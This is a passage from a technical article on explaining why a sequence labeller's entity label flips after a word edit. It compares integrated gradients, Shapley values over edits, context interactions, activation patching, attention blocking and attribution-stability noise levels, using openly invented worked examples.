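$$\frac{dF(x(\alpha))}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i^{(1)} - x_i^{(0)})\,\frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

$$F(x^{(1)}) - F(x^{(0)}) = \sum_i (x_i^{(1)} - x_i^{(0)}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

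Each term of the last sum is the attribution of one embedding value, and a word's attribution is the sum of these terms over its embedding values. This is the integrated gradients formula with the original sentence as the baseline. The attributions add up to the change in the margin, and we don't have to choose how to represent a missing word.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains a similar change in score for language models. It replaces the embeddings of some tokens in a prompt with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, then converts the differences between the original and altered embeddings into contributions that add up to the change in score.

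### Why every unedited word gets zero

Each attribution in the formula has the factor $x_i^{(1)} - x_i^{(0)}$, the change in that input. If a word is the same in both sentences, this difference is zero for all of its inputs, so the word's attribution is also zero. In the Hyderabad pair, "blunder" gets exactly zero, even if "hours" would have had no effect without "blunder".

Sarpong and Commey list this property as an axiom called missingness, which requires a feature that equals its baseline to get no credit. The axiom is sensible when the baseline stands for absence, but otherwise it can hide important evidence. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), a black baseline gives a dark melanoma zero importance because its pixels hardly differ from black. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*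 (2020) describes the same failure for dark objects in photographs. One can choose another baseline for images, such as random noise, but the baseline for an edited pair has to be the original sentence, or the attributions no longer explain the change between the two sentences.

After a one-word edit, the edited word therefore gets the whole change in the margin. If replacing "minutes" with "hours" raises the margin from −1 to +1, "hours" gets +2 and every other word gets 0. Running the labeller on both sentences and subtracting the margins gives the same number, so the integration shows only that the edit caused the flip, which was already clear.

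Shapley values have the same limit if the original sentence is the baseline, because replacing a word with itself never changes the output. The context's influence is included in the edited word's score. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the effect of replacing one variable is the sum of its own effect and all interactions that involve it. In the *x*₁*x*₂ example, dividing the change directly gives 0 to the context word and 1 to the edited word, although the edit would not have changed the output if *x*₁ had been 0.

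### Several edits at once

Dividing the change is more informative when a sentence has several edits. In Srinivasan and Vajjala's Syria example, the last sentence differs from the original in both the name and the time word. The margins below, location minus organisation, are invented. Three of their signs match the published labels, but "Syria" with "hours" has no published label.

| Margin | "minutes" | "hours" |
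|---|---|---|
| "Syria" | 4 | 4 |
| "Hyderabad" | −1 | 1 |

The margin changes by −3, from 4 for the original sentence (Syria, minutes) to 1 for the fully edited one (Hyderabad, hours). The simplest way to divide this change between the two edits is to make them one at a time, which Mei and Lin call a walk. If the name changes first, the margin goes from 4 to −1 and then to 1, so the name gets −5 and "hours" gets +2. If the time word changes first, the margin stays at 4 and then falls to 1, so "hours" gets 0 and the name gets −3. Both walks add up to −3, and the sentences give no reason to prefer either order.

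Shapley values average each player's effect over all the orders in which the players can join. The players here are the edits, and each word stays as it was in the original input until its edit is applied. The Shapley value is (−5 − 3)/2 = −4 for the name and (2 + 0)/2 = +1 for "hours".

Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*, used Shapley values in this way on text. They studied models that score corrected sentences, and divided the change in score among the individual corrections. They compared this with two shortcuts, "Add", which applies each edit alone to the original sentence, and "Sub", which undoes each edit alone in the edited sentence. Both then rescale the results so that they add up to the total change. The table shows the results of all these methods on the invented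 margins.

| Method | Syria → Hyderabad | minutes → hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, name first | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Walk, time word first | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Shapley values | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Add | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Sub | −9 | +6 | −3 |

Sub gives such extreme values because its unscaled results, −3 and +2, add up to only −1, so it triples them. If they added up to +1, rescaling would reverse both signs, and if they added up to 0, rescaling would be impossible.

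Shapley values avoid the rescaling, but they also need careful interpretation. "Hours" gets +1, but changing "minutes" to "hours" doesn't raise the margin by 1 in any sentence. It raises the margin by 2 next to "Hyderabad" and by 0 next to "Syria". This difference of +2 is the interaction between the two edits, and each edit's Shapley value includes half of it. If the margin for "Syria" with "hours" had been 6, both walks would have given −5 for "Hyderabad" and +2 for "hours", and there would have been no interaction.

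The total of −3 also does not show the label flips. The predicted label is location in both the original and the fully edited sentence, and only the sentence with "Hyderabad" and "minutes" has a negative margin. With so few edits, it is best to report all four margins along with the Shapley values.

In an example from Goto and colleagues, six corrections to a sentence lowered its score by only 0.027. Changing "u" to "you" contributed −0.361, four other corrections together contributed +0.366, and the sixth contributed −0.033. Edits to a labeller's input can likewise have large, opposite effects even when the margin hardly changes overall.

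They also tested whether the scores were consistent. They merged all edits whose scores had the same sign into a single edit, recomputed the scores, and checked whether the merged edit's score matched the sum of the separate scores. Shapley values were more consistent than Add or Sub overall. A trustworthy division of the change must do well on this test, but doing well doesn't establish faithfulness, because the test only compares a method's scores with each other.

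Each additional edit doubles the number of sentences to label, so *k* edits give 2ᵏ sentences, two of which the labeller has already processed. Two changed names and three changed context words require 30 more runs, which a labeller can easily handle. Goto and colleagues found exact values impractical for more than 11 edits. Averaging over 64 random orders took at most about a second per sentence, but was inaccurate for one of their three scoring models. For that model, the average error was 0.066, which is larger than the average size of the exact values, 0.052.

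Edits also fall into natural groups, such as names and context words. Mei and Lin describe the Owen value, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which one group is complete before the next one starts. For two names and three context words, this needs at most 20 different sentences, including the original and the fully edited one, compared with 32 for ordinary Shapley values. The group totals show how much of the change came from the names and how much from the context. The individual scores generally differ from ordinary Shapley values, so one should choose the groups before seeing the results.

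Integrated gradients can also divide a change among several edits, and the number of steps doesn't have to double with each edit. But the path from "Syria" to "Hyderabad" passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. Mei and Lin consider the method suitable only where the points in between are meaningful, and prefer exact Shapley values when there are few inputs. By that standard, Shapley values are the better choice for most edited pairs.

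### Finding the unedited words that matter

Neither method shows which unedited words made the edit matter. For this, one has to make the same edit with and without a given context word *c*, and compare the effects:

$$I_c = \bigl[F(x^{(1)}) - F(x^{(0)})\bigr] - \bigl[F(x^{(1)}_{\setminus c}) - F(x^{(0)}_{\setminus c})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the edit's effect with *c* in place, and the second is its effect with *c* hidden. In the Indianapolis case, the label changed from location to organisation when "begins" replaced "closes". The sentence later mentions games in two other cities. Suppose the margins are as follows, again with invented numbers.

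| Margin, location minus organisation | "closes" | "begins" | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "games" in place | 2.5 | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| "games" hidden | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The interaction is −3.5 − (−1.5) = −2.0, so 2.0 of the 3.5-point fall depends on "games". Without "games", the verb still lowers the margin, but not by enough to flip the label. The interaction provides new information, whereas the attribution of −3.5 to "begins" does not.

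Subtracting two leave-one-out maps gives the same number. Hiding "games" shows that it contributes 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5 in the "closes" sentence and −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5 in the "begins" sentence, a difference of −2.0. So the word supports location before the edit and organisation after it. Subtracting maps is therefore the more useful procedure after a one-word edit, provided the difference has a clear meaning under the method that produced the maps.

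The measurement takes little compute. The Syria sentence has ten tokens besides the place name and the time word, so hiding each of them in both sentences takes 20 runs, plus two for the complete sentences.

Leave-one-out still misses the contribution of two words when either one is enough to produce the full effect. Suppose "games" and "Cincinnati" both indicate sport, and the edit has an effect of −3.5 if either is present but only −1.5 if both are hidden. Hiding either word alone leaves the effect at −3.5, so both interactions are zero, although the words together account for −2.0 of the effect.

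Shapley values can handle this if the quantity to divide is the effect of the edit. For every set *S* of context words left in place, compute

$$v(S) = F(x^{(1)}_S) - F(x^{(0)}_S)$$

while the labelled name and the edited word always stay visible. The Shapley values of *v* add up to the effect in the full context minus the effect with all context hidden. In the example, if no other word matters, "games" and "Cincinnati" each get −1.0, and the remaining −1.5 is the effect of the verb without any context. For the ten context tokens of the Syria sentence, this takes 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 runs, half as many as the exact Shapley values for all twelve tokens of one sentence. For longer sentences, one can sample sets of words or group them into phrases.

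Sun describes explanations that give a score to every pair of tokens. Explaining a one-word edit requires only the pairs that include the edited word. Sarpong and Commey also cover the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups of words. This index is for cases where an edit affects the prediction only if two particular context words are both present.

Whether an edit interacts with a context word can depend on the target score. If the edit lowers the margin by 2 both with and without the word, their interaction is zero when the margin is the target. When the target is the label's probability, the interaction can be large if the margin is large in one case and close to zero in the other, because the probability hardly changes when the margin is large. This is another reason to explain the margin.

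### Unnatural sentences

All these calculations run the labeller on partly edited sentences that nobody wrote. Some read naturally, such as "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four hours", but others do not. Goto and colleagues give the example of changing "model's prediction" to "prediction of the model", which their software can treat as one deletion and one insertion. Making only the insertion gives "model's prediction of the model".

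Sarpong and Commey describe the general problem for two features that always have the same value in the data. A model trained on such data has never seen an input where they differ, yet Shapley values and leave-one-out depend on its output for those inputs. Mei and Lin recommend treating features that can't change separately as a single player. In text, this means a plural subject and its verb should change together.

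Hiding context words causes a milder version of the problem. A mask's effect on the margin cancels in the interaction if it is the same in both sentences, but not if the labeller responds differently to "closes with [blank]" and "begins with [blank]".

Another option is to fill the gap with a plausible word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a method for images that fills in removed pixels based on their neighbours. For text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes ReaGent, which replaces words with RoBERTa's predictions to keep the input close to ordinary language. For an edited pair, the same replacement should go into both sentences; otherwise the interaction also includes the difference between the replacements. Averaging over several replacements also helps, because a single one may be too similar to the original word. If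 "matches" replaces "games", for example, the sentence is still about sport and the interaction will seem smaller than it is.

### When the edit changes the number of subwords

Integrating from one sentence to the other requires a matching vector for each token. Suppose a model keeps "Syria" whole but splits "Hyderabad" into three pieces. The original sentence then has twelve vectors and the edited one fourteen, so $x^{(1)} - x^{(0)}$ is undefined. Adding two blanks at the end of the original makes the lengths equal but misaligns the words. The ninth vector belongs to "in" in the original and to the second piece of "Hyderabad" in the edited sentence. Every word after the name then looks edited and can get a nonzero score because of the misalignment rather than any influence on the flip.

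Placing the blanks directly after "Syria" keeps the later words aligned. However, the path then starts from a sentence with two blanks, so one has to check that its margin matches that of the real original. Another option is to use only replacement names with the same number of pieces. This is simple but may exclude the rare names that are most likely to cause problems.

Shapley values over edits avoid the problem because the name is replaced in the text before the model splits it into subwords, so the name is one player regardless of its length. Mei and Lin suggest the same solution for loan records that don't match between two years. Interactions with context words are also unaffected, as long as the program finds the labelled word again in each version of the text.

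Before subtracting one map from another, one should add up the scores of each word's pieces. The subtraction is then done word by word, treating the old and new names as a single unit. The toolkit by Sarti and colleagues can combine subword scores into word scores before it compares two maps.

Prompted language models can have this problem in their output too, since "location" and "organisation" may be split into different numbers of pieces. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, criticises earlier attribution work for ignoring such mismatches. It computes the probability of the whole word, including the probability that the word ends there. Otherwise, the score of "organisation" would also include the probability of "organisational".

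In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does not require matching tokens between inputs. They studied how two language models judge ethical dilemmas when the prompt suggests that the author is in the wrong. They kept the model's written response fixed so the outputs lined up even though one prompt was longer. Then they trained a small network to adjust the model's internal vectors under one prompt until its next-word probabilities resembled those under the other. Finally, they integrated gradients from no adjustment to the full adjustment to give each position a share of the change.

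Since the network can adjust every position, words that are the same in both prompts can receive high scores. Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks and words from the question. To check the scores, Im and colleagues switched off ten adjustments per text, one at a time. The median rank correlation between an adjustment's score and the effect of switching it off was 0.58 for the first model and 0.68 for the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for the size of the adjustment alone. In the second model, however, the adjustments reproduced only 48% of the difference between the prompts, so the scores explain only about half of it.

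They did not test labellers, but an adaptation could compare the label scores of the words that both sentences share. It would need many edited pairs of the same kind for training, so it would suit a recurring type of flip better than a single case like Hyderabad.

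## Tracing the change inside the model

Suppose the interactions show that replacing "closes" with "begins" flips the label of "Indianapolis" mainly because the sentence contains "games". Activation patching can then narrow down where in the network information from these words is combined, which the interactions don't show. It copies an internal state, such as one token's vector after one layer, from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the idea to language models from mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause, here the text edit, reaches its effect.

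### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. For an edited pair, the first run processes the original sentence and saves the internal states. The second processes the edited sentence and records its margin. The third processes the edited sentence again, but overwrites one state with the saved one and lets the rest of the network continue from there. The recovery is the share of the lost margin that returns:

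$$R = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{edited}}}{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{edited}}}$$

If the margin is 3 for the original sentence, −1 for the edited one and 2 after the patch, the recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 75%. The label changes back once the margin passes zero, which here takes a recovery of only 25%, so both the recovery and the label are worth reporting.

Some studies use a different formula. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) copies states from a prompt about an entity the model knows into a prompt about one it doesn't, and divides the patched margin by the original margin. In the example, this formula gives 67% for the same patch and −33% with no patch.

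### Layers, positions and heads

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with whole token vectors and moving to smaller parts later. In a BERT labeller that picks each label separately, the results of patching after a one-word context edit are known in advance at two points. Before the first layer, the sentences differ only at the edited word, so copying its vector undoes the edit and recovers 100%. After the last layer, each word's label scores depend only on its own vector, so copying the labelled word's vector recovers 100% and copying any other recovers nothing. Patching between these points can show at which layers the effect moves from the edited word "begins" to the labelled word "Indianapolis", and whether it passes through "games" on the way.

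As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a state copied from a late layer already includes the results of all the earlier ones, so a high recovery does not mean that the patched layer itself computed the relevant information. A recovery of 95% from patching "Indianapolis" after layer 10 shows that the information is present by then, but it may have been present since layer 4.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) notes that in models that read only from left to right, the words before the edit have the same states in both runs, so patching them has no effect. In BERT, the edit can affect the state of every word from the first layer on.

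Flair's recurrent design has fewer places to patch. If its recurrent network has one layer, the vector for "Hyderabad" depends on the word's own representation, the state arriving from the left and the state arriving from the right. All three can differ between the "minutes" and "hours" sentences, because the backward character model reads the time word before the earlier words. Copying them separately and in pairs would show which ones flip the label. Copying all three must recover 100%, so this also checks the code.

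Transformer layers also contain attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. One can patch the output of a single head. Path patching goes further by letting the copied output reach only one later component. This shows whether a head affects the label through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head only amplifies the effect.

Patching several layers at once can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The effect of a joint patch is therefore a result for the whole group of layers and can't be attributed to the middle layer.

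The choice of which word to edit also affects which parts of the model patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the end. Patching detected only one of them when the edit replaced the second "John" with "Mary", but almost every variant of the method detected all three when the edit changed the first two names instead. In a sequence labeller, patching may likewise identify different parts of the model depending on whether the edit swaps a name or changes its context.

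### Which way to copy

So far the copy has gone from the original run into the edited one, which tests whether a state is enough to restore the label. The reverse copy tests whether the original label can survive without that state. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose the margin depends on two states, A and B, and we patch only A:

| The original margin requires | Original A copied into the edited run | Edited A copied into the original run |
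|---|---|---|
| Both A and B from the original | 0% restored | 100% lost |
| Either A or B from the original | 100% restored | 0% lost |

Someone who patched in only one direction could conclude that A is irrelevant. It makes sense to patch both ways, since neither member of an edited pair has to be the "correct" one and both runs are needed anyway.

The second row describes redundancy, which is common in these networks. Some heads have little effect until another head fails, then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. A head's measured effect can therefore be much smaller than its normal contribution.

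### How the recovery figure can mislead

A patch can get a high recovery figure by breaking the model. If it destroys all the useful information and leaves location and organisation with equal scores, the margin is 0. This counts as 25% recovery when the original margin is 3 and the edited margin is −1, but as 75% when they are 1 and −3. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at each label's score separately. A genuine recovery should bring both scores back towards their original values.

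Averages over many pairs can also depend on a few pairs in which the edit barely changed the margin. If the edit moves the margin from 0.1 to −0.1, for example, a disturbance of 0.1 counts as 50% of the lost margin. Dividing the average restored margin by the average lost margin avoids this problem.

Using probabilities instead of margins can hide components that lower the original label's score. In the "John and Mary" experiment, two heads lower the score of the right name. The edit had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03 on average, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the heads. They found both when they used the difference in raw scores. The measure also affected how important the last token of the subject looked. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, that token had 4.33 times the effect of the subject's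 middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by score difference.

Many studies have no edited sentence, so they add random noise to the word vectors instead. In Zhang and Nanda's tests of factual recall, the peak effects measured with noise were two to five times as high as those measured with real word replacements, and they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. Noise isn't needed when studying a small edit, because the edited sentence already contains a real replacement.

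### Blocking attention in an encoder

Three studies from 2026 use these methods on altered inputs or on BERT-like encoders, but none tests an ordinary NER tagger. The closest, *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), studies Laya, a model that reads a text, a question and several answer options in one pass. A marker token precedes each option's name and one-sentence description, and the model computes one score at each marker. As in a BERT labeller, attention runs in both directions and the scores come from particular tokens. However, Laya's options compete across markers, whereas a labeller's labels compete at a single token.

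Khan and colleagues moved each option's name to another option's description, so that "billing", for example, stood next to the rule for a different department. The model is supposed to choose by the description, but on 320 synthetic questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

To find where this happens, they blocked attention. In each layer, a token assigns a weight to every token it can attend to, and the weights add up to 1. Setting a token's score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its weight zero and redistributes the weight it would have had among the remaining tokens. When they blocked the markers from attending to their own option's name in layers 16 to 19 of 28, the share of answers that followed the name fell to 15.0%. Blocking this in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share to 16.2% and hardly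 changed accuracy on the unswapped questions (90.3% to 90.0%). Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the share by less than 6 points in any group of four layers. Blocking their attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the share to 86.2%, so information from the names and descriptions reaches the markers at about the same depth and competes there.

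Khan and colleagues located the same layers by patching, copying states from the unswapped run into the swapped one. The table shows the recovery on the 160 questions about equipment failures and sentiment.

| States copied | After layer 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 1% | 3% | 14% | 70% | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| Names | 88% | 87% | 86% | 66% | 47% | 21% | 0% |
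| Descriptions | −2% | −2% | −4% | −2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

Information from the swapped names passes to the markers in later layers, so it is useless to repair the markers before this happens or the names afterwards. After layer 16, the recoveries for markers and names add up to 136%, so these percentages are not shares of a whole.

No single attention head was responsible. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average, and the largest drop in name-following answers was 8.8 points. How strongly a head attended to the names was also unrelated to its effect (a rank correlation of 0.01), although the correlation across groups of layers was 0.73. This supports the warning in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that attention patterns are not enough to establish causal importance.

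They also examined a version retrained on examples with shuffled names, which followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the descriptions brought this back to 55.9%. The model still processed the names but normally gave more weight to the descriptions. A labeller retrained to resist name swaps could likewise keep its old mechanism for using names.

All the questions were synthetic and all the models were variants of Laya, so the layer numbers are unlikely to carry over to a labeller. The researchers had predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network, and 9 of their 12 written predictions failed.

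### Corrupted text in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They measured the effects on the output of four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. In the smallest GPT-2, changing 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words altered the generated text about equally (by 58% and 57%). But the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, rose more with random tokens (from 3.9 to 8.6) than with random words (from 3.9 to 7.4).

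Chan and colleagues used patching on only two of the six edits, random tokens and shuffling, because only these keep the number of tokens the same. They patched only the smallest GPT-2, copying the output of one of its 144 heads at a time from the clean run. Recovery was higher for heads that tend to copy the token they attend to, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. A separate analysis that accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights gave correlations of 0.73 and 0.51. They caution that this doesn't prove copying is the cause, since these heads may be influential in general.

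The patching experiments left out the synonym edits, which most resemble the edits that flip labels. Replacing 30% of a passage is also a much cruder change than turning "minutes" into "hours", and these models predict the next word rather than a label.

The study also compared the hidden states directly. Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two tables with one row per token and one column per vector component. After subtracting each column's mean to get $a$ and $\tilde a$, it computes

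$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert a^\top \tilde a \rVert_F^2}{\lVert a^\top a\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde a^\top \tilde a\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Identical states score 1. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity, while shuffled text stayed comparatively similar. But typos also change how the model splits words, and although Chan and colleagues cut the texts to the same length, the rows of the two tables no longer match word for word.

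A labeller allows a more direct comparison, between the vectors of the same word in both sentences. This is a cheap way to see how far an edit has spread, but it can't show whether the label depends on the change. After the last layer of a softmax labeller, each label's score is a weighted sum of the word's vector *h*, plus a constant, so

$$F_{\text{edited}} - F_{\text{original}} = (w_{\mathrm{LOC}} - w_{\mathrm{ORG}})\cdot(h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

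A small change along $w_{\mathrm{LOC}} - w_{\mathrm{ORG}}$ can flip the label, while even a large change at right angles to it does not affect the margin. Similarity can therefore suggest which layers to patch first, but low similarity is not evidence of a cause.

### Sixty-two numbers in a frozen BERT

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish AI-written from human-written text, leaving BERT's own weights unchanged. The classifier's input was the vector of the special token at the start of each text, taken from all twelve layers, for a total of 9,216 numbers. They then selected the numbers that the classifier relied on most consistently, which they call neurons.

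In one example, they replaced 62 of these numbers in a human-written news article with those from an article by a Cohere language model. The probability of "AI" rose from 0.7% to 65.4%, a change in the margin from about −5.0 to +0.6. But the same procedure flipped the prediction for only 47 of 750 human-written texts. Across six text generators, the flip rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.2%, 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of the same size. It was highest for Cohere, where the classifier was also least accurate, as one would expect if many texts there start with small margins.

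Replacing the selected numbers with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, and by 1.06 points for Cohere. The other numbers evidently contained much the same information. So changing a small set of numbers can be enough to flip some predictions, even though the classifier is nearly as accurate without them.

The study says less about the inside of BERT than its title suggests. Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored numbers and reran only the classifier, so a change in layer 3 could not affect layer 4. Since the classifier is linear, the effect of each patch on the margin is simply

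$$\Delta F = \sum_{k \in S} w_k\,\bigl(z_k^{\text{donor}} - z_k^{\text{target}}\bigr)$$

where *S* is the set of replaced numbers, *z* their standardised values and *w* the classifier's weights. This shows what the classifier reads but not how information travels through the network. The two texts in each patch were also different articles, not an original and its edited copy.

### A name replacement in a token classifier

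With an ordinary labeller, one could start with a sentence in which replacing one place name with another changes the label from location to organisation. The two names should have the same number of subwords, which rules out some examples. Even Khan and colleagues could patch only 86% of their option names. A twelve-token sentence has 14 positions once two special tokens are added, so patching each position after each of BERT's twelve layers takes 168 runs, or 336 for both directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes patching as compute-intensive and gradient-based estimates as faster but more approximate, though there is little reason to approximate for a model and a sentence this small.

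Here the edited word is also the labelled word, so the map has to be read differently from that of a context edit. Copying the name's vector recovers 100% both before the first layer and after the last, so only the layers in between are informative. If recovery falls to 60% after layer 6, the surrounding words' vectors already carry information about the new name, and later layers use it to predict the label. If recovery stays near 100%, the difference runs almost entirely through the name's own vector.

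Attention blocking can then show which context words contribute to the change. The test blocks the name's attention to "blunder" in both sentences and compares the effect of the name swap with and without the block. This is an internal version of the interaction computed by hiding a word, but the word stays in the sentence, so other tokens can still attend to it and pass its information on. Closing these indirect routes would require blocking those tokens' attention to "blunder" as well.

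Two controls are easy to run. The first is to copy a state from a run back into the same run, which should change nothing and changed nothing in the Laya experiments. The second is to repeat the analysis on sentences where the same swap did not flip the label, which helps separate the cause of the flip from the normal processing of a different name.

With a CRF, the vector that needs patching may belong to a neighbouring word. In the earlier two-token example, copying token 1's last-layer vector would recover all of the change in the sequence margin, while copying token 2's would recover none of it.

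### From where to what

A patched run combines states that no single sentence would produce. The vector for "Indianapolis" may come from a sentence with "closes" while the vectors for neighbouring words already reflect "begins". Heimersheim and Nanda expect this mismatch to disturb a model less than replacing the vector with zeros or an average would. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of intervention might shift their layer boundaries by a layer or two, so saying that a labeller combines the words "in the middle layers" is safer than naming layer 7.

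Finding exactly where the change occurs doesn't show what the model computes there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) makes this point about its own patching results, which show where information flows but not what it is. If copying the vector for "games" restores the label, that vector may encode that the sentence is about sport, that a team name is likely, or merely that the verb was "closes".

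To choose between these explanations, one can write a simple algorithm with a named variable, such as whether the context is sport, and use it to predict the results of new patches. If the vector stores this variable, patching in a state from a sentence about a cricket match should push "Indianapolis" towards organisation, and patching in one from a sentence about a trade fair should push it towards location, even though neither sentence contains "begins" or "closes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches in which the network and the algorithm agree.

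*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) ran such a test on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The variable was the relation between the two words that differ between the sentences. Because computing power was limited, the full test covered only the most promising of 36 candidate locations, which was in the third layer. At that location, BERT behaved like the algorithm on four large subsets of the examples, but not on the whole dataset.

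*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extended the search to 14 variables in eleven of BERT's layers. It calculated success rates using only interventions that involved a change in the output label. A test on a labeller needs the same restriction, because otherwise an algorithm that always predicts "no change" would be correct on every patch that has no effect.

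## Checking whether the explanation is itself stable

In the Indianapolis example, replacing "closes" with "begins" changed the contribution of "games" from +0.5 to −1.5 and flipped the label. Suppose that replacing "closes" with "ends" changes the contribution of "games" just as much but leaves the label the same. The shift would then do little to explain the flip, because it also happens when the label doesn't change. Before interpreting the difference between two maps, we therefore need to know the explanation's stability, meaning how little it changes when the input changes slightly.

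### A noise level for attribution maps

Edits that cause no flip can serve as the comparison. For one edited pair, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the explanation method twice on the original sentence. Exact methods give the same map both times. LIME may not, and *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) uses the term "inherent instability" for this difference between runs on identical text.
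2. Collect harmless edits of about the same size as the one that caused the flip, ideally at the same word. They must leave both the correct and the predicted labels unchanged and hardly move the margin.
3. Compute a map for each edited sentence, always for the same target score.
4. Measure how similar each map is to the original one. The spread of these values is the noise level.
5. Do the same for the edit that caused the flip, and see whether its map differs more than those of the harmless edits.

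For the second step, we can use a rule from Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They replace at most *k* words with synonyms and require the score of the predicted label to move by no more than a threshold τ. They then search for the edit that changes the map most, but a noise level should come from ordinary edits, so it is better to draw the edits at random.

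The usual measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the *n* words by attribution in both maps and uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each word:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The table below shows invented ranks for six context words in the Indianapolis sentence, with rank 1 going to the word that most strongly supports location over organisation. "Kansas City" counts as one word.

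| Edit | Kansas City | Cincinnati | games | verb | at | with | ρ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("closes") | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | location |
| "ends" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 | location |
| "finishes" | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.89 | location |
| "concludes" | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | location |
| "matches" for "games" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.77 | location |
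| "begins" | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.49 | organisation |

The four harmless edits give correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, and "begins" gives 0.49, so its map changed more than any of theirs. Had "begins" given 0.83, its map would have changed no more than synonyms can change it. Four edits are too few for a firm conclusion, because "begins" would have a one in five chance of the lowest correlation even if it were an edit like any other. With nineteen harmless edits, that chance would be one in twenty.

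A correlation over the whole map can also miss a large change in one word's contribution. In a sentence of twenty words, a word that falls from third place to last while the others keep their order lowers the correlation only to 0.77. It therefore makes sense to compute a noise level for each word too. If harmless edits change the contribution of "games" by at most 0.4, a change of 2.0 is well above the noise. Gan and Ji (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, developed a statistical test of this kind for images. It checks whether a feature's importance differs significantly from noise and gives a confidence interval for its score.

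The change in the attribution map must exceed the noise level, but that alone is not enough. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the attributions add up to the margin minus the baseline's score, so an edit that moves the margin by 3.5 has to change the map more than one that moves it by 0.1. It therefore helps to have a second comparison group of edits that move the margin about as much without crossing zero, for example from 6.0 to 2.5. If their maps change in the same way, the explanation describes the model's normal response to such an edit, and the label flipped only because the margin started close to zero.

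### How the choice of measure affects the result

Some studies use the top-word flip rate, the share of texts in which the word with the highest attribution changes after the edit. By this measure, the table gives the opposite result, because "Kansas City" no longer has the highest attribution after two of the four harmless edits but still has it after "begins".

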